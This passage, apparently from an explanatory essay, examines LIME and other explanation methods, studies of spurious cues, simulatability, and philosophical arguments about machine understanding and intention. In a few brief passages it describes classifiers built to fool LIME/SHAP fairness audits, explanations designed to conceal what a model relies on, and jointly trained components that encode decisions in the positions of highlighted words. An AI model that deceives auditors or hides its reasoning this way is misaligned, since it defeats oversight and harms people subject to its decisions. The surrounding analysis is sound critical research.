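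The toy example also shows a weakness, because the user never sees the wrong cue "Smith". The importance score favours features that appear in many explanations, so a cue that affects only a few inputs is the first to drop out when the budget is small. The method also has to explain every candidate before it can choose which ones to show. At the 2016 speeds given earlier, explaining 1,000 candidates would take up to 50 minutes for the random forest and about a week for the image network. Images pose a further problem, which Ribeiro and colleagues left open. A patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another, so it is unclear what the columns should be.

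### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested submodular pick with simulated users. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews in each class, so it no longer helped predict the class. They then trained pairs of random forests that had almost the same validation accuracy but differed by at least 5% in test accuracy.

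The simulated user read some explanations, marked any artificial features in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on the marked features. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest most reliably with LIME and submodular pick, and the advantage over random picking was greatest when the user saw only a few explanations. But the simulated user immediately recognised every artificial feature it saw, which real users cannot do.

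The next experiment used real people and the two newsgroup classifiers described at the start. The cleaned version did worse than the original on held-out posts but better on the new web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited online workers who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six posts, with at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. There were 100 workers for each combination of explanation method and picking method. Workers did well with every combination, and best with LIME and submodular pick.

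Other workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each looked at ten explanations of ten words each and marked words to delete, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without them. Ten people did the first round. In the second, five new people worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and in the third, five more worked on each of the next 50, which produced 250 classifiers. A round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. Workers removed about 200 words over each sequence of three rounds when the posts were chosen by submodular pick, compared with 157 when they were chosen at random. The classifiers from submodular pick also did better on the web pages, which the workers did not know existed.

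These are good results for people without training, but many of the wrong cues were obvious to anyone. The workers who compared classifiers also knew that one of the two was better, whereas a developer usually has only one classifier and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

The best-known of the 2016 experiments used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 others, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were right, and the other two were a husky in snow labeled a wolf and a wolf without snow labeled a husky.

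The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
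| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the conditions were favourable. The cue was conspicuous, both mistakes pointed to it, and almost half the students had guessed it without any explanation. They also knew from their courses that classifiers pick up such cues. No group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. No group saw a sound classifier either, so the experiment doesn't show how often explanations would make people distrust one without good reason.

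### When the cue is unknown

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) also planted cues, in a more demanding test of 15 explanation methods, including LIME. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a neural network to tell birds from dogs. The network then sorted animal-free pictures of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

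Adebayo and colleagues compared each method's highlighted areas with an ideal map that marks only the background. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. LIME scored 0.59 against this map and 0.88 against a second map, which also accounted for how the method explains the background on its own. By their rule of thumb, these scores indicate moderate and high similarity, so LIME did point to the background.

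LIME and the other methods were much less useful for finding mislabelled training data. The researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label and trained a network on them. They then compared explanations of this network's predictions with explanations of the predictions that a network trained on the correct labels made for the same pictures. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all the methods, so a person would have had little chance of spotting the wrong labels.

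People do not always reject a model when its explanations highlight the background. In one study, 54 participants rated from 1 to 5 whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier. With three explanation methods, the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, and 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's explanations highlighted unexpected parts of the picture, but some still recommended it. This part of the study did not include LIME.

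In all these experiments, the researchers knew which cue to look for. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues examined what happens when the user doesn't know the cue. They planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They called a model faulty if its spurious score for the cue was above 0.85, and normal if its scores for all three cues were below 0.1.

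The researchers tested four methods that draw heat maps from a network's gradients, a method called TCAV that measures reliance on concepts chosen by the user, and influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction. They did not test LIME. When they knew the cue and it was visible, the heat maps highlighted it, but the blurred background was hard to detect even when they knew about it. For pictures without the cue, no method conclusively revealed the model's reliance on it.

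The heat maps also produced false alarms. The table shows how closely the heat maps for dog photographs containing the tag matched a map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With input gradients, the tag stood out slightly more for the model that did not rely on it. The methods separated the models better on the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the faulty model and 0.46 for the normal one. Some of these apparent false alarms may reflect a real but weak influence of the tag, because a model with a low spurious score can still respond to the tag without changing its decision.

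Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate models for deployment on a scale from 1 to 5. They warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. Without explanations, both groups gave the faulty model a median rating of 4. Unwarned participants who saw explanations gave it a 3 with each of the three methods tested. That is lower but not a clear rejection, and those who saw influence functions also gave the normal model a 3. Among warned participants, only those using TCAV rated the faulty model as low as 2.

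We can partly work out by reasoning how much of this applies to LIME. The problem of the missing cue clearly does, because LIME divides up the picture it is given, and if the picture has no tag, no patch can receive the tag's weight. A blurred background is also hard for LIME because, as with the sepia tone discussed earlier, hiding one patch leaves the rest of the background unchanged. False alarms may be different. Given enough samples, LIME assigns a coefficient near zero to a patch that has no effect on the classifier's outputs. But LIME hides a tag by painting over it, and the classifier may react to the paint.

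Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown cues than people can see in them. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted cue (a small square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell which kind of model explanations of the remaining 60 came from. Guessing would be right half the time.

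With heat maps from Integrated Gradients, the reader was right 72% to 83% of the time on a set of simple flat shapes and 99% to 100% of the time on a set of three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it did almost as well on pictures that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to the cue, although people see nothing suspicious in those heat maps.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Adebayo and colleagues studied what people can detect, while Cardozo and colleagues studied what a trained program can detect. The program learned from 140 models, half of which relied on the cue it was meant to detect. A developer with one classifier and no idea what might be wrong has no such collection to train a program on. Cardozo and colleagues also did not test LIME.

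### Whether explanations help people predict outputs

A person who knows what a classifier relies on should be able to predict its output on new inputs. Researchers call this ability simulatability and use it to test whether explanations help people.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such a test with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one version, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the other version, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted the model's output for an edited copy, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. Hase and Bansal included as many wrong predictions as right ones, so students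 could not succeed by giving the correct label.

The study tested five explanation methods on the Adult census records and a set of film reviews. LIME improved accuracy on the census records by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. On film reviews it improved accuracy by 0.99 points, with an interval from about −9 to +11. No other method clearly improved accuracy on either dataset in the combined results from the two versions of the test.

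This is the best evidence that LIME helps people predict outputs, but it is not very strong. The p-value for the census records was 0.014. With ten combinations of method and dataset, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be roughly 13% even if none of the explanations had any effect.

One of the film reviews shows how LIME can mislead a reader. The model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, but its prediction changed to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had listed all three original words, but all five words on its list had coefficients below 0.04 in size. Without the three words, the surrogate's output would be its intercept of 0.91 plus the other two coefficients, or at least 0.91 − 0.08 = 0.83, so a student who trusted it would have predicted "positive". Measuring the surrogate's error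 on the edited review would have exposed the problem.

Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating on both datasets, 5.36 for census records and 4.78 for reviews, although it had made almost no difference to students' accuracy on the reviews. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more likely to predict correctly when they rated an explanation highly.

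Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave people more opportunity to learn. Participants worked with models that detect fake hotel reviews, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance. During training, participants guessed the model's output and then edited the review to make the model less confident, while the prediction and explanation updated as they typed. In the test, they did the same without explanations. For a classifier based on the language model BERT, neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients clearly helped people predict the model's outputs or lower its confidence.

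Even exact weights did little to help people predict a model's outputs when they had to remember those weights, so LIME's possible inaccuracy was not the only problem. Arora and colleagues also used a logistic regression and showed participants its actual coefficients. These participants predicted 54.5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 53.1% for those who saw no explanations. They did lower the model's confidence by more, 8.9 points against 5.9.

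A global surrogate did help people with BERT. Arora and colleagues trained a single linear model to imitate BERT on all reviews, and showed participants its coefficients and the words with the largest ones. These participants became significantly better at lowering BERT's confidence, probably because people can look for, add or remove the listed words in any review, while a LIME explanation describes only the review in front of them.

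More recent studies suggest that the form of an explanation has to suit both the data and the reader. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the weights of a global linear surrogate with the rules of a decision tree in a study with 340 people. Weights helped most in predicting wine quality ratings, where the relationships were close to linear, while rules helped most with mushrooms, where the relationships were not. In both cases, people found it harder to change an input so that the output changed than to predict the output.

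In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without using an explanation method. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. The researchers controlled how accurately a heat map marked that stretch. Chance performance was 50%.

| Overlap of heat map with the right stretch | Average accuracy in predicting the AI |
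|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Even with completely correct heat maps, only 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the outputs. Of those 23, 12 could say that the AI used peaks and valleys. Of the other 11, nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. Participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide. The group with the least accurate heat maps did barely better than chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

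A heat map shows which part of an image a classifier relies on, but not which feature of that part it uses. A reader who sees a wolf's head highlighted may assume that the classifier responds to the shape of the snout, when it might be responding to the brightness of the fur. Researchers are now applying similar tests to language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares how well people can predict a model's behaviour on changed inputs from feature weights put into words and from the model's own account of its reasons.

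### Why sensible cues do not clear a model

Confirmed reliance on a wrong cue counts against a classifier, even if its explanations for other inputs look sensible. For example, a classifier has this fault if adding a hospital's tag to 100 X-rays changes its prediction for 90 of them. How serious the fault is depends on how often the cue will occur in use and how much harm a wrong prediction does.

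An explanation that merely looks strange is weak evidence of a fault. *Minimalistic Explanations* (Schuessler and Weiß, 2019) reports a small pilot study that reduced photographs of everyday objects to the parts that supported a label, chosen either by people or by LIME. Fifteen participants rated how far they would trust a classifier with each explanation, assuming that a machine had produced all of them. The human choices averaged 3.83 out of 5 and LIME's averaged 2.99. People seem to trust explanations that resemble their own reasoning, but a classifier can use legitimate evidence that a person would not have picked.

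A developer can show that a classifier relies on a wrong cue by finding one. A list of sensible cues gives much less support to the conclusion that the classifier has no serious fault of this kind, because the developer would also have to rule out cues they have not thought of, in inputs they have not explained.

Rare cues are especially easy to miss. Suppose the hospital tag appears on 1% of X-rays. If a developer explains ten X-rays chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that none of them has a tag. With 100 X-rays, the chance is still 37%. Submodular pick improves the odds by searching a larger pool, but only if LIME gives the tag enough weight to include it in an explanation. The image parts used in the explanation may also be unable to represent the cue. Adebayo and colleagues cite a neural network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which may affect the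 whole image rather than one patch.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) warn that someone can design a classifier so that its explanations conceal what it relies on. A bank defending a refused loan might have reason to do this, unlike a developer debugging their own model. In such disputes, Bordt and colleagues recommend testing the decisions directly instead of relying on explanations from the party under examination.

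Sensible explanations would not have been enough to rule out wrong cues in the cleaned newsgroup classifier. It no longer used many of the words that had made the original look absurd, and people rightly preferred it. But its accuracy fell from 88.6% on held-out posts to 69.0% on the web pages. Ordinary differences between newsgroup posts and web pages may explain part of that drop, and unnoticed wrong cues may explain the rest.

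## Whether a surrogate explanation can show that a model understands

Suppose a classifier labels a patient's case "flu", LIME lists headache and sneezing as the main reasons, and a doctor would have named the same symptoms. This agreement does not by itself show that the model understands flu. A sensible list can omit wrong cues that the classifier also uses. Even if the classifier uses no wrong cues and really does rely on these symptoms, we would still need an argument that only a model that understood the disease would rely on the symptoms an expert would choose.

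If a student can explain well why a patient has flu, an examiner can usually infer that the student understands, because a good explanation is hard to give without understanding. But a LIME explanation comes from a separate program, not from the classifier. That program works out the explanation from the classifier's outputs, and it would produce a list in the same format for any classifier.

The agreement with the doctor may also simply come from the training labels. If doctors supplied those labels, and they diagnose flu partly from headache and sneezing, then those symptoms predict the labels. Any model that fits the labels well will tend to rely on them.

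### Three accounts of understanding

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, treat understanding as an ability. Teachers judge students by their exam answers, not by inspecting their brains, and Barman and colleagues see no reason to judge machines differently or to require a human-like mechanism. They propose three kinds of question. What-questions ask for facts, such as the charge of the electron, and why-questions ask for explanations. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened under other circumstances. These are the most demanding because the agent needs a good explanation and has to know where it applies. An agent that can answer only the easier questions still understands, but to a lesser degree. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) extends the idea to technology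 and argues that different types of technological understanding call for different sets of counterfactual questions.

On this ability account, the evidence that a model understands is a record of correct answers to varied and unfamiliar questions. A flu classifier only returns probabilities, so it cannot answer why-questions, but it can answer a narrow sort of counterfactual question, such as what the diagnosis would be if this patient had no headache. LIME's perturbed samples are questions of roughly this sort, but LIME doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so wrong answers shape the explanation as much as right ones do. Many of the questions also have no correct answer, such as whether "I this movie" is a positive review.

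*Why We Care About Understanding* gives a structural account, on which a system understands a domain if it has an internal model of how the domain's parts connect and this model helps it predict new data. A novice driver may know the rule "if the temperature gauge is in the red, pull over". A mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid that cools the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, so can work out which repair will help. The paper rejects the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that understanding is simply practical mastery. Two people can have the same record of success but organise their knowledge differently, and the difference will show when conditions change.

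Nobody can directly observe such an internal model in another person, so the paper lists what it calls fallible indicators of one: concise explanations from principles, accurate predictions, success on hard cases, good answers to counterfactual questions, and errors that follow a pattern. These indicators work for people because a person could hardly do all of these things without an internal model. That link is less certain for machines, so the structural account also calls for evidence from inside the machine.

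Beckmann and Queloz (2025), who also wrote the other paper, apply the account to language models in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that one model can contain memorised fragments, shallow rules of thumb and well-organised representations. It then makes more sense to ask which mechanism handles a particular task than whether the model as a whole understands.

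Anyone who claims that a model understands also has to say what it is supposed to understand. Chen treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and both need specifying. *Why We Care About Understanding* illustrates this by comparing Johannes Kepler with a stenographer. Kepler condensed Tycho Brahe's planetary records into three laws by finding regularities in the planets' motion. A stenographer could also shorten the records, by finding regularities in the notation, but would learn nothing about the planets. Similarly, a sentiment classifier may capture which words go with five-star ratings without capturing anything about films.

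In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) denies that any program could understand something merely by running. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, some AI researchers in the late 1970s claimed that computers already understood some natural language. Searle's example was a program that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger.

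Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese. He follows the rules so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same rules has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

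Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. A critic can reply that the man's head now contains a second system that does understand Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, because the second system would have only rules for which squiggle follows which. The dispute rests on intuitions about an odd case, and no agreed test settles it.

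Searle accepts that machines can think, since he says that brains are machines that do. In his view, understanding depends on the causal powers of the physical machinery. Another material might have the same powers, just as some chemical other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. Evidence for understanding would therefore have to concern the machinery, and neither a LIME explanation nor a perfect exam score could supply it.

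### What two different models can share

The main argument against the doctor's inference does not depend on Searle:

1. LIME queries the classifier on a set of perturbed samples and uses no other information about how it works.
2. Two classifiers that return the same outputs on those samples therefore get the same explanation.
3. One of the two may understand the subject while the other does not.
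4. The explanation alone therefore cannot show that a classifier understands.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from how LIME works. People can disagree about step 3, and the best-known argument for it uses an imaginary machine. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The machine looks up the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one, and types the next sentence from it.

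This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He rules out only certain kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies. He would call Martians intelligent if they talked and traded with us, even if their minds worked on quite different principles from ours.

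One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block mentions an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is.

For a short text, a lookup table small enough to store could get the same LIME explanation as a classifier. Removing words from a text of ten different words gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, counting the full and empty texts. A table with one row per version could store the classifier's output for each, so LIME would explain the table and the classifier in the same way. For 30 different words, the table would need about a billion rows, which would still fit on a memory stick.

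*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, rejects his conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Barman and colleagues would also judge a system by what it can do. Step 3 holds even if these views are right. Unlike Block's machine, the table of 1,024 rows has no answer for the next text, so it fails the ability account too. The explanation of the one text it can handle does not show this failure.

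Someone can also exploit step 2 on purpose. Using data on reoffending, researchers have built a racially biased classifier that passes fairness audits based on LIME and SHAP. In principle, such a classifier only has to give unbiased predictions on the samples that the audit uses.

### Eleven numbers for 1,024 outputs

Two classifiers can get the same explanation even if they disagree on the samples, because LIME discards most of the information it collects. With 5,000 samples of a ten-word text, LIME would typically query about nine in ten of the 1,024 versions that can be made by deleting words. The surrogate then reduces the classifier's outputs to ten coefficients and an intercept. Even if LIME queried every version, the outputs could change in 1,024 − 11 = 1,013 independent ways without changing any of these 11 numbers, as long as the outputs stayed between 0 and 1.

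This follows from a property that Mardaoui and Garreau proved for text and Garreau and von Luxburg proved for tabular data. With many samples, LIME's coefficients are linear in the classifier, so if one function is the sum of two others, its coefficients are the sums of theirs. Mardaoui and Garreau present this as an advantage because it lets people study the explanation of a random forest through the explanations of its trees. Linearity also means that adding a pattern of changes to a classifier does not change the explanation if the pattern's coefficients are zero.

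The two-word example has such a pattern. A simple word counter starts at 0.65, subtracts 0.4 if the text contains "not" and adds 0.1 if it contains "good". Lowering its output by 0.15 for "not good" and the empty text, and raising it by 0.15 for "good" and "not", gives the sentiment classifier from the worked example. These changes sum to zero over all four texts, over the two with "not", and over the two with "good", so they don't change an equal-weights fit. Making the opposite changes to the word counter gives a third classifier, which gets the combination of the two words backwards.

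| | Word counter | Classifier from the worked example | Backwards classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for "not good" | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Output for "good" | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Output for "not" | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Output for the empty text | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| LIME coefficient of "not" | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| LIME coefficient of "good" | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Effect of adding "good" to the empty text | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
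| Effect of adding "good" to "not" | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The classifier from the worked example reverses the effect of "good" after "not", as a reader of English would. The word counter ignores negation and treats "not" as a bad word. The backwards classifier treats "good" as a bad word on its own and as a good word after "not". LIME gives all three the same two bars, which look sensible because "not" counts against the text and "good" counts in its favour. Anyone who takes these bars as a sign that one of the models understands negation has to accept them as a sign that all three do.

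Changing the kernel width separates these three. At q = 0.5, the coefficient of "good" falls to 0 for the classifier from the worked example and stays at +0.1 for the word counter. But every other width has its own patterns that don't affect the fit. Combining widths recovers only some of the missing information, because the kernel for text depends only on how many words are missing. For ten words, the coefficients depend on at most ten averages for each text length from one word to nine, plus the outputs for the full and empty texts. Explanations at every possible width would therefore give a reader at most 92 independent numbers about 1,024 outputs.

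### Whether fidelity helps

A defender of LIME can reply that nobody should read the coefficients without checking the surrogate's fit. In the worked example, this check distinguishes the word counter from the classifier, since R² is 1 for the counter and 0.65 for the classifier.

This is a good reason to report R², but a high R² doesn't show that a model understands. The model that ignores negation gets the perfect score, because a linear surrogate for text only adds up a weight for each word and so best fits models that do the same. Someone who looked for sensible words and a high R² would choose the wrong model. A model that handled negation, irony and comparisons well would often get a low R², because these depend on how words combine.

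The score also does not distinguish the classifier in the worked example from the backwards one. The surrogate has an R² of 0.65 and an RMSE of 0.15 for both. Its individual errors do differ, since its output for "not good" is too high for one classifier and too low for the other.

Adding a term for the pair "not" and "good" also distinguishes all three classifiers. Its coefficient is 0 for the word counter, −0.6 for the classifier from the worked example and +0.6 for the backwards one. But with ten words, a surrogate with every pair has 56 numbers, which is a lot to read and still far fewer than the 1,024 possible subsets of those words. The argument therefore applies to any explanation short enough to be practical. Such an explanation cannot establish understanding by itself, though it may still be useful, and someone who also queries the classifier may be able to tell whether it understands.

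### How severe a test the explanation provides

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false. She calls such tests severe. A severe test also seldom rejects a true claim, and statisticians usually try to estimate the rates of both kinds of error.

LIME and SHAP, the most popular explanation methods, fall short of this standard. In their usual form, they give no margin of error for a coefficient and don't indicate how far from the input the explanation holds. They also don't test whether changing a feature would change the output, as its coefficient suggests. The R² that LIME stores measures how well the surrogate fits overall, not the chance that a particular coefficient is wrong. Critics can therefore fairly ask why people should trust the explanation more than the classifier, which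 at least has a score on held-out data.

Comparing an explanation with an expert's opinion is also a test, and how severe it is depends on which alternative it is meant to rule out. Suppose an expert marks the six most important words in a 30-word review before seeing the explanation, and LIME then lists six words. If LIME picked words at random, at least four would match the expert's less than 1% of the time, so four matches are strong evidence against random picking. But they are hardly any evidence against a word counter, which would also pick out the emotional words. The test is weaker still if the expert sees LIME's list first and only has to find it reasonable.

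Comparing a model's outputs for "not good" before and after deleting "good" is a more severe test of how it handles negation than the whole explanation of that text. The deletion raises the output of the classifier in the worked example but lowers the outputs of the other two classifiers.

Some newer methods do set limits on error. Anchors, a later method from the researchers who developed LIME, explains a prediction with an if-then rule that holds for at least a chosen share of similar inputs. In the worked example, if an output below 0.5 counts as negative, one such rule is that any text containing "not" is negative. This rule holds without exception for both the word counter and the classifier, so even an explanation that is never wrong can fail to show whether a model handles negation.

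The demand for severe tests is thus a criticism of how LIME is commonly used more than of LIME itself. Users can estimate a coefficient's error by running LIME repeatedly, and can check the features it marks as important by deleting them, though both require more queries to the classifier. An explanation that passed these checks would be good evidence about which features the classifier relies on, but the claim that the classifier understands would need a separate severe test.

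### How explanations can still count as evidence

Surrogate explanations are most likely to help show whether a model understands on the ability account, which holds that understanding comes in degrees and shows in performance. On this account, evidence only has to raise or lower the probability that the model understands, and explanations of its predictions on many varied inputs can do this.

LIME's explanation of "not good" does not distinguish the three classifiers in the two-word example, but its explanation of the one-word text "good" does. In that second explanation, the coefficient of "good" is the output for "good" minus the output for the empty text, which is +0.4 for the classifier in the worked example, +0.1 for the word counter and −0.2 for the backwards classifier.

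Longer texts allow a similar comparison. If a classifier is linear, a word's LIME coefficient should have the same sign in every text, because the classifier's weight for the word determines that sign. If "sick" counts in favour of a skateboarding video and against a hotel, and the difference isn't sampling noise, the classifier is doing more than adding up fixed word weights.

Bayes' rule shows how much such a finding should change someone's mind:

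odds after = odds before × (probability of the finding if the model has the ability ÷ probability of the finding if it does not)

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 20% chance that a classifier can correctly label new sentences with negation, and an 80% chance that it only counts words. An explanation of one review then lists sensible words. Either kind of model would yield such a list 90% of the time, so the examiner's estimate should stay at 20%.

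The examiner then explains the model's classifications of 50 pairs of sentences, one negated and one not, and finds that words of praise get much lower coefficients in the negated sentences. If this pattern would appear 80% of the time with a model that handles negation and 5% of the time with one that only counts words, the likelihood ratio is 16. The odds that the model handles negation rise from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Without the pattern, the ratio would have been 0.20/0.95, and the probability would have dropped to 5%. These figures are invented, but they show that an explanation is evidence of an ability only to the extent that a model without it would probably have produced a different explanation.

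The result also depends on which alternatives to understanding the examiner considers. A classifier that has memorised "not good" and a few dozen similar phrases would show the same pattern in many of the 50 pairs but fail on "hardly what I would call good". Another 50 pairs of the same kind would not expose it. Explanations together are strong evidence of understanding only if the inputs differ in ways that would make each likely alternative fail.

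A change in coefficients also shows only that the classifier responds to context, which the backwards classifier does too. To find out whether a classifier responds correctly, the examiner has to compare its outputs with the correct labels, and this doesn't require LIME.

Explanations can show where a classifier with a record of right answers may fail. The newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting" was one such sign. One confirmed wrong cue is stronger evidence than a list of sensible ones, so explanations are generally more useful for lowering the estimated probability that a model understands than for raising it.

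On the structural account, the same collection of explanations is weaker evidence. If the explanations of a model's mistakes had something in common, they might bear on one of the indicators, errors that follow a pattern. But a word counter's mistakes also follow a pattern, since it repeatedly misjudges negated praise. The pattern shows that the model has picked up some structure, possibly that of word frequencies rather than of English. If Beckmann and Queloz are right that good and poor mechanisms coexist in one model, sensible explanations for some inputs are also little evidence of which mechanism handles the rest. For Searle, the collection would be no evidence at all, because a program that understood nothing could produce every explanation in it.

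## Whether a surrogate explanation can show that a model has intentions

When "hate" has the largest coefficient in the explanation of "I hate this movie", the coefficient indicates that the word affected the classifier's score. Saying that the classifier was looking for angry words also attributes a goal to it, which needs separate evidence.

### Why readers see a purpose

People attribute goals to very simple things. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed moving shapes to viewers, who described them in terms of emotions and intentions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research in the social sciences, concludes that people will also expect explanations of AI in terms of belief, desire and intention.

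An experiment on self-driving cars supports this. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues asked 54 people to explain what a car did in 14 traffic scenes, and 382 others to rate the explanations. People referred to mental states as readily for a self-driving car as for a human driver. The more an explanation seemed to refer to a purpose, the better and more trustworthy the raters found it.

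Intentions are useful for predicting what people will do. Someone who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual road is closed, so the goal predicts where they end up better than a list of turns would. A LIME coefficient doesn't similarly show whether a classifier would reach the same output using other features if the ones it usually relies on were missing.

Coloured words may encourage the habit, because people also mark text. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) point out that readers may wonder who marked a passage and why, perhaps to summarise it or to flag a contradiction. They had 50 online workers rate how important one word in each of 150 review sentences was to a model. The colours supposedly showed importance but were random. The ratings followed the colours, but also depended on other things. For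 example, short words got lower ratings, and strong sentiment raised them. Using bar charts instead of colours removed the effect of word length. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that the colouring of neighbouring words also changed the ratings. Neither team asked about goals, but people who misread a word's importance could easily misread its purpose too.

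### Causal and social attribution

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, divide explanations of behaviour into two parts. Causal attribution identifies the chain of events that led to the behaviour. Social attribution is the beliefs and goals an observer reads into that chain, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". If a translation system always translates "doctor" with a masculine form, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit belief system.

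Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation "aligned" if the model also behaves as readers would expect from the intent they attribute to it. An explanation can be faithful without being aligned. They reject closing this gap by making explanations more convincing, because someone who wants to understand a decision does not need persuading that it was right.

The main example is a type of text classifier with two components. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor receives only those words and chooses the label. Researchers usually call these highlights faithful because the predictor has no other input. A reader will naturally assume that the predictor bases its choice on what the highlighted words mean.

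A highlight can be faithful by the usual standard even if the predictor ignores the highlighted words. If the component that selects the highlight trains together with the predictor, the two could develop a code in which marks near the start of a review stand for "positive" and marks near the end for "negative". The predictor could then classify the review from the position of the marks alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg checked whether the marks carry such information by training another classifier to predict the decision from only the positions of the selected words. The table shows this classifier's accuracy for two of the designs they tested.

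| Dataset | Chance | Components trained together | Components trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| Electronics reviews | 50.0% | 60.8% | 58.4% |
| News topics | 25.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| Medical evidence | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

In most cases the pattern predicted the decision clearly better than chance. A second test used only the length of the selected text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. For film reviews, these predicted the decision 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same measures of the full text.

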